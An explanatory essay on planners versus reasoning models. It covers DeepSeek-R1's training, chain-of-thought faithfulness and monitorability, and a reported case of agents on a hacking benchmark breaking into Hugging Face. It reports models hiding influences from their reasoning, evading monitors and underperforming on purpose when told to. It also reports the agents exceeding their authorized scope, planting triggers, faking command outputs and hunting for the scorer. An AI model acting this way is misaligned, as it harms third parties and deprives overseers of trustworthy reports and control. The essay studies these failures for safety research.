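In the pan example with a penalty of 5, the detour has a cost of 7 and going straight has a cost of 9, so a policy that goes straight has a gap of 2. Engineers can reduce the gap with a larger network or more training, and an explicit world model can generate as many practice questions as they need. But both terms in the gap use the same `C` and `M`, so a policy can have a gap of zero and still burn someone if the world model wrongly predicts that the person will stand still.

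### Checking a policy against its planner

If engineers keep the planner after training a policy on its results, they can run both on the same situation and compare their choices. They should compare how good the two choices are, not just count how often they differ. In the Hex experiment, the networks often chose a different move from the search, but many of those moves may have been about equally good.

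The test cases should include situations that the policy itself gets into. A policy that makes a small mistake may reach a situation the planner would have avoided, and a test set drawn only from the planner's runs would not show what the policy does next. Anthony and colleagues used positions from the apprentice's games for further training for the same reason.

Random checks can show that serious mistakes are uncommon. If engineers check 3,000 random cases and find no serious mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. A search like the one used to label the chess data takes about 1.5 seconds per position on average, so checking 3,000 cases would take 75 minutes on one computer. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about 3 million cases, or 52 days on the same computer.

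They can also check decisions while the system is running, but checking every decision would use up the computation that amortization saves. For the search and learned controller that Bansal and colleagues compared, checking one plan in 2,250 would double the number of predictions.

So engineers have to choose which decisions to check. They could run the planner when the policy is unsure, but this would miss confident mistakes. The chess program consulted Stockfish when several moves scored above 99%, which helped it finish won games, but this rule wouldn't help if the network wrongly gave one losing move 99% and the others much less. A robot would probably do better to run the planner whenever a person is nearby, regardless of how confident the policy is, though this still depends on the robot detecting the person.

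The KataGo experiments show that rare mistakes are easier to find with an adversary trained to look for them, but this can take a lot of processing time. Training the adversary that found the ring trick took about 2,223 days of computing on a single graphics processor. The adversary exposed KataGo's error by playing the games to the end. Comparing KataGo's network with its search would often have missed the error, because both could wrongly evaluate the ring as safe.

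## Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning

When asked for a proof or a working program, current language models often work towards an answer by writing intermediate text called a chain of thought, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Developers train these reasoning models with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, which its developers describe in unusual detail, had no Stockfish or other search program to learn from. Reasoning models are harder to classify than planners or ordinary trained policies, because they do much of their work at run time but nobody wrote down an objective for that work.

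### The parts of a reasoning model

At each step, the network takes the question and the text so far, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. With `q` for the question, `c` for the chain of thought and `y` for the answer, this amounts to

`c ~ π(q)`, then `y ~ π(q, c)`

where `~` means that the program samples from the network's probabilities. The network's weights are a trained policy whose actions are tokens. The chain of thought is run-time computation, because every token becomes input for the later ones. Neither a cost function `C` nor a world model `M` appears in the formula.

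| Part | Planner | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| What picks the action | A search over predicted costs | The network, one token at a time |
| Run-time computation | Predicting and scoring candidate plans | Writing the chain of thought |
| Cost function | A separate part of the program | None; the reward is used only in training |
| World model | A separate part of the program | None; knowledge of the world is spread through the weights |
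| Record of alternatives | A log of candidates and scores | Whatever the model happens to write down |

A reasoning model's prompt often states a goal, such as "reach 32 with these numbers", but the model only receives it as input. Training determines how the model responds, and no part of the program checks the answer against the prompt. A planner's cost function is different because the search applies it to every plan it considers.

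Millidge thought that a learned search might form when a network's output becomes input for its later steps. Reasoning models work this way, so they are a good place to look for a learned search.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a language model that had only learned to predict text and trained it on problems with checkable answers. The result was an experimental model called R1-Zero. Each training step had four parts:

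1. Sample. The program picks 32 questions, and the model writes 16 answers to each, all with their own chains of thought.
2. Score. A set of rules checks each final answer against the known solution or, for code, runs test cases. The model also earns a reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers.
3. Compare. The program calculates an advantage for each answer, which measures how its reward `r_i` compares with the rest of its group: `A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)`.
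4. Update. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to a question are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

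The update maximizes the group's average of

`min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL`

Here `ρ_i` is the new probability of answer `i` divided by its old probability. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a set range in one update. `D_KL` measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and `β` sets the size of the penalty for this.

The advantage applies to the whole answer. If the model makes two failed attempts, corrects the mistake and then solves the problem, training reinforces the failed attempts along with the correction. This may help explain how backtracking can spread without anyone teaching it. Training also reinforces reasoning that had no effect on a correct answer as much as the reasoning that produced it.

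Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought became much longer, and it checked its work and tried alternatives more often. At one point in training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more when reconsidering a reasoning step.

DeepSeek chose fixed rules over a learned reward model for these problems because it had found that models learn to exploit a reward model's errors during large-scale training. Planners exploit errors in a learned cost function in much the same way, but at run time.

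R1-Zero's text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of readable examples, then added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which slightly reduced performance. Later in training, a learned safety reward scored the entire response, including the reasoning, while a learned helpfulness reward scored only the final summary. Training that targets the text of a chain of thought can make it less informative, because the model may learn to change what it writes while its underlying computation stays the same.

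DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero, and reported that it did not work for them. There were too many options to search. With 35 legal moves per position, looking three moves ahead in chess gives about 43,000 lines of play, but three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 give 10^15 sequences. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each node, which could leave the model stuck with a mediocre solution. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that it was also hard to train a precise enough value model to guide the search, so the language model couldn't keep improving itself through search as AlphaZero had.

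Tree search may still be useful for language models despite that failure. *DeepSearch* (2025) built it into reinforcement learning for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, which the paper presents as a record for that size, and training took 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. But DeepSeek showed that a model can learn to reason well without an explicit search, so developers have less reason to include one that an inspector could read.

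### Backtracking in text and ranking samples

A language model can also work together with a separate program that searches. In the number game Countdown, a player has to combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A program could sample several answers from a model and rank them by their distance from the target:

| Sampled answer | Result | Distance from 32 |
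|---|---|---|
| 30 + 25 − 3 × 4 | 43 | 11 |
| (30 − 25) × 4 + 3 | 23 | 9 |
| (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 | 32 | 0 |

The program picks the last answer, and anyone can see why by reading the line of code that states its objective. If someone changes the target to 23, the program picks the middle answer without needing new samples. A trained policy still proposes the answers.

A reasoning model might instead write that 43 is too high, go back, and try subtracting 25 from 30. The same weights produce the attempt, the judgment that it failed, and the decision to try something else. A user can change the target in the prompt but can't edit the standard the model uses to judge its attempts, because that standard isn't stored in a separate place.

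Writing the search as text has the advantage, though, that the model can use what went wrong in one attempt to choose the next. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods which sample answers separately typically can't take account of earlier attempts, so they waste effort on repeats.

Developers can combine the approaches. When DeepSeek used repeated sampling to choose R1-Zero's answers, its AIME accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. The standard method is to take the most common answer. An inspector can read that whole rule, but it doesn't explain why most of the samples agreed.

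### Whether the text works as a search

Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in chains of thought: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. They trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the game Countdown with the same reinforcement learning. Both played poorly at first. After about 30 steps, Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60% accuracy, compared with 30% for Llama. Qwen already checked results and backtracked fairly often before this training, while Llama rarely did.

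To test whether the habits mattered, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on examples that contained them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with wrong solutions worked as well as correct ones, provided they showed the same habits. But when the researchers replaced the chains with equally long strings of meaningless placeholder tokens, accuracy stayed at 30–35%, so the benefit came from the habits and not just from having more tokens to compute with.

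This is good evidence that backtracking and checking in the text help a model solve problems, but weaker evidence that any particular sentence affects what the model does next. Bush and colleagues edited a plan inside the Sokoban network and saw the network's moves change. Gandhi and colleagues changed the model's training data, and didn't test whether deleting "this is too high" from one chain of thought would change the next attempt.

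Their experiment also shows how a search can become less readable while it improves. Earlier in training, Qwen wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later, it often listed one attempt after another without comment and stopped at the right one. It must still have distinguished the right attempt from the wrong ones, but an inspector could no longer read how it did so.

Researchers are still working out how to classify chain-of-thought text. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) labels steps that infer something new, break a goal into parts, backtrack, or verify an earlier step. It finds that most self-checking in reasoning models tests whether a step is logically valid. A planner's cost function, by contrast, scores how desirable an outcome is. A reader who finds many correct arithmetic checks in a chain of thought may still not know what goal the result was meant to serve.

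A model that tries alternatives may still explore poorly. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested models on a game where players combine elements to discover new ones. DeepSeek-R1 came close to human performance and repeated known combinations less often than conventional language models did. But it made more failed attempts at new combinations than humans or OpenAI's o1, and no more successful ones. These are early reasoning models, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well current ones explore.

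### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If reinforcement learning only makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably, an inspector could learn a lot about the trained model by sampling the base model (the version before that training) many times. Sampling the base model would miss any new strategies that the training added.

Yue and colleagues argue for the former in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in `k` attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability `p` each time, the chance of at least one success is `1 − (1 − p)^k`. The trained models did better when they had one or a few attempts, but their base models solved more problems when `k` was large. An invented example with two problems shows how this could happen:

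| Problem | Base model, 1 try | Base model, 256 tries | Trained model, 1 try | Trained model, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | about 100% | 90% | about 100% |
| B | 2% | 99.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 16% | 99.7% | 45% | 50% |

Training made the model much better on a single try by concentrating it on the method that solves A, but the model lost a rare method that solved B. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning paths that the trained models used. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new paths.

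The Countdown results partly fit this view, because Llama gained little from reinforcement learning until it had examples of backtracking to build on. But the limit may depend on the training method. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues against such a limit when training follows a curriculum, meaning a planned sequence of problems. The 2025 measurements also can't establish a limit for models trained since then with different methods and more computation.

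Even if the base model already has every strategy the trained model uses, an inspector who samples the base model can easily miss the rare ones. Training could make a rare strategy common if it earns reward, and the inspector would have to recognize that strategy as important before training.

### Whether the text gives the real reason

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought were faithful. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was a statement that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer, and another was the answer itself, placed in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was present, the hint had very probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. On average, Claude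 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

The researchers also trained a model in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned reward. It learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of the questions, but in most of the settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In many cases, a reader would have found an argument for the wrong answer and no mention of the hint.

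A low rate of mentions can still be useful if the same thing influences a model repeatedly. If the model mentions a hint 25% of the time and each case is independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one of ten chains will mention it. At a 2% rate, the chance falls to 18%. More samples won't help if the model has learned never to mention the influence.

The hints were also easy to use. A model can copy an answer without writing anything about it, but a complicated plan may need more steps than fit in one pass through the network. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, argues that on hard enough tasks a model has to use its text as working memory, so at least part of a harmful plan should appear there. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the paper. As Gizmodo notes, it called this way of watching AI agents valuable but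 "fragile", because developers could lose it by changing how they train or build models.

OpenAI later measured how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict a model's behavior from its chain of thought. According to a summary by Winsome Marketing, the study used 13 evaluations and found the leading models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Reading the chain of thought worked much better than watching actions alone, and longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier. This fits the working-memory argument. It is also compatible with the hint experiments, because a chain of thought can omit what influenced an easy answer and still reveal much of a long plan.

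### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest widely released model, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on September 3, reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model's documentation, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes monitorability as "significantly lower" at most output lengths. Forkast puts Sol's ability to control its chain of thought at 16.1% and Astra's at 60.9%. The increase, which Forkast calls an improvement, means that the model can more easily keep something out of the text an inspector reads.

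In some tests, OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring. The model could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them when told to carry out sabotage. These results show what Astra can do when instructed, not what it tends to do. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage of documentation that says OpenAI's standard evaluations also found Astra's chain of thought less revealing about misbehavior. The same passage describes separate tests in which nobody encouraged the model to hide anything.

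OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is what one would expect from Korbak and colleagues' argument. However, more capable models may be able to evade monitoring on tasks that need more reasoning, because they can do more in each forward pass and need to write less down.

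OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. If the flagging system relies on the chain of thought, some of this drop could come from reduced monitorability. Suppose two models each misbehave 100 times, but one reveals it in 80 cases and the other in 40. The second model would get half as many flags for the same behavior. Astra also did better in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, so the improvement may well be real, but the flag count alone can't establish that. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models without depending on the chain of thought.

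As a precaution, developers can hide the chain of thought from the automated graders that assign rewards in training, so that the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look good to them. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, according to METR, which evaluates AI systems. DeepSeek, by contrast, scored the reasoning directly in its safety reward for R1. The hint experiments and Astra show that hiding the chain of thought from graders doesn't guarantee that it stays informative.

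### Reasoning in latent states

A model doesn't have to reason in words. In an ordinary transformer, each token takes one pass through a fixed stack of layers. A looped transformer sends its latent state through some of the same layers several times before it produces a token:

`h_(k+1) = f(h_k)`

Here `h_k` is the latent state after `k` rounds and `f` is the repeated group of layers. Adding rounds lets the model compute for longer without writing more text.

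Reasoning is much harder to inspect when it moves from words into the latent state `h`. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information. A latent state of 4,000 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 64,000 bits, and the numbers have no words attached. In 2024, Hao and colleagues trained a language model called Coconut to feed its latent state back in as its next input instead of choosing a word. They found that a single state could represent several possible next steps at once, which let the model explore them in parallel. Such a model may search more thoroughly than one that writes out a single line of reasoning, but leave less for a person to read.

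Astra uses looped transformers (Fortune, 2026), and Forkast links this design to Astra's less legible reasoning. But Fortune found that several of the safety experts alarmed by the decision to use it did not necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, warned that even if OpenAI went no further, others might. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

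Researchers can sometimes read latent reasoning. The Sokoban network DRC also repeats its layers before acting, and researchers used probes to recover its plans and were able to change those plans. But they knew that a plan would consist of moves and box positions on a small board. A language model might be reasoning about anything, so an inspector would first have to decide what to look for.

### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

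In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No file contained the agents' objective, so investigators had to work it out from what the agents had written and done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they did this.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must break into a target program using one specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Its creators estimate that this is impossible for about 30–40% of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags. But the ExploitGym paper led them to believe that a scorer would also examine their records and reject any flag obtained without the specified vulnerability.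 About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other shared ideas on a message board they had improvised in a software repository. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI hadn't set up any check of how they got the flags, so they could have submitted the ones they already had for full marks.

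In a planner, an inspector could separate a mistake like this from the goal. Getting a passing score would be part of the cost function, and the belief that the scorer would reject the flag would be a prediction of the world model. The inspector could correct the prediction, run the search again, and see whether the planner still chose the attack. With these agents, the belief and the goal appeared in the same text and came from the same weights.

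The investigators had about 1,300 records with raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long. They used AI agents to read most of the material, at an estimated cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. To find out why agents joined the attack, they had the AI agents label the records of 100 that joined at the busiest time. Each record could have several labels:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
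|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

AI agents labeled the main motive as understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 agents, and as finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. The labeling agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled METR's staff.

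Other behavior is also consistent with the agents wanting to deceive a scorer. They planted hidden triggers that would report back when the scorer ran, and they developed ways to fake the recorded output of their commands. They showed little interest in changing their chains of thought, even though a scorer with full records could have read those too. METR suggests they may have learned not to worry about this because OpenAI tries to avoid training on that text. If so, OpenAI's precaution helped keep the evidence readable.

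But the investigators couldn't make the most direct check of the inferred motive, which was to run one of the attacking agents again, tell it that no scorer would read its records, and see whether it still joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers came from an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident, and METR had no access to it. The organizers of Anthropic's audit of a planted objective could tell the teams whether they were right, but there is no known answer for the Hugging Face agents.

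A single motive wouldn't explain everything the agents did. Some gave up what they thought was their own chance of success to run experiments for the others. One decided to do this after weighing the value of the information to the group against its own poor prospects. An agent scored on its own task has no obvious reason to do this. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to work together in certain cases, which might explain the behavior, but METR didn't investigate the training.

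### Whether the agents did what they were asked

LeCun blames this incident on badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents, and sees no need to explain it by hidden goals. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He calls such incidents totally preventable. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* similarly argues that the agents broke out to serve an assigned goal and had no goals of their own.

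The sandboxes failed because the agents shared a software repository that didn't keep its users' activity separate, which let them communicate. Proper isolation would have prevented the message board. METR's findings also give little sign that the agents were pursuing a grand aim unrelated to the benchmark.

But the agents' instructions limited them to the specified vulnerability, and many recognized that the attack went beyond it. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the activity malicious and decided not to take part. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none alerted anyone. If "asked" refers to following the prompt, the agents did not do what they were asked. LeCun's description fits better if "asked" means getting a passing score, but the prompt restricted how they could get one.

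The maze with the red doors suggests one way the difference could have arisen. When a task has a proper solution, a model earns the same reward for finding it as for satisfying the scorer, so training may not show which of the two the model has learned to pursue. On an impossible task, the two goals lead to different behavior, as they did with the blue door. METR didn't investigate whether this happened in training, and other explanations are possible.

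The explanation affects what engineers should fix. A better sandbox would have protected Hugging Face from these agents, but it would not change what the same model does when its work requires access to the outside world and the easiest way to score well is one its user has forbidden.
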